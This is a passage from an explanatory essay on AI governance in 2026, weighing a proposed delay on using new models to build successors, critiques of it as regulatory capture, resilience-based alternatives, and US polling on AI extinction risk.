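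Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The government could also block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, because he thinks it's infeasible, doesn't want authoritarian states to get ahead, and believes that people can build AI safely. In his essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also says that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules.

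The delay calculation gives a rough test of the speed limit. If a year's delay has to cut extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points, a 75-day wait has to cut it by about 0.05 points. That is more than the superforecasters' entire estimate for 2050, but only about a twentieth of the AI experts' estimate. So people who accept the superforecasters' estimate and count only present lives should probably oppose the wait, while people who accept the AI experts' estimate could reasonably support it. The wait would do less harm than this calculation assumes if companies kept using their existing models to develop medicines.

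David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses making many small, specialised models can't. If an audit cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but triple the cost of a $5 million one. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones that people can download and alter.

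Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is too kind a word, because the big companies created these rules themselves. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he doesn't trust the industry to police itself, least of all a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan and considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate".

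A company's interest in a rule is a reason to have somebody else write it, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked in September why companies need permission to slow down. His question is fair, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some training voluntarily. But a company that slows down alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, which is why the July letter asked for tools that would apply to everyone.

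Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would prioritise resilience over restricting who can build AI. They want society to get better at absorbing and repairing harm, whoever causes it, through measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against hackers and viruses. They fear that restrictions would concentrate powerful AI in a few companies, so that a single failure or abuse of power could affect everybody.

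Most of these measures are worth having even if the risk of extinction is tiny, which is a big advantage when experts disagree so much about its size. Resilience, however, helps much less against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to repair anything. A government unsure of the risk could start with the measures that both camps support, such as incident reporting and outside testing, and develop the ability to stop a training run without yet using it. It would need stronger evidence before signing an agreement like Scher's, which would require it to give up far more.

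The US government has done little of this. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### What the public wants

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About as many gave that importance to protecting workers, but only about half gave it to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China.

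We can't tell from the answer "too fast" which danger people have in mind, since someone might choose it out of fear for their job. A Quinnipiac University poll in September was more directly about survival, and Our World in Data reports that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But a person can be somewhat concerned about a 1% risk or a 50% one, and neither poll included a question about what people would give up to reduce the risk.

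People surveyed at a Harvard book event in March 2026 answered separate questions about probability and priority. The first question was the one AI researchers had answered in 2023 about the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that "companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". For priority, they rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the 2023 statement in its original words.

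Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 93% agreed with the statement beforehand and 96% afterwards. Their median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Newcomers changed their estimates the most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges, so the percentages don't represent the views of the public.

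Before the event, 43% of these people put the risk below 40%, yet almost all agreed that AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Respondents could agree without deciding how much money AI should get or which other priority should get less.
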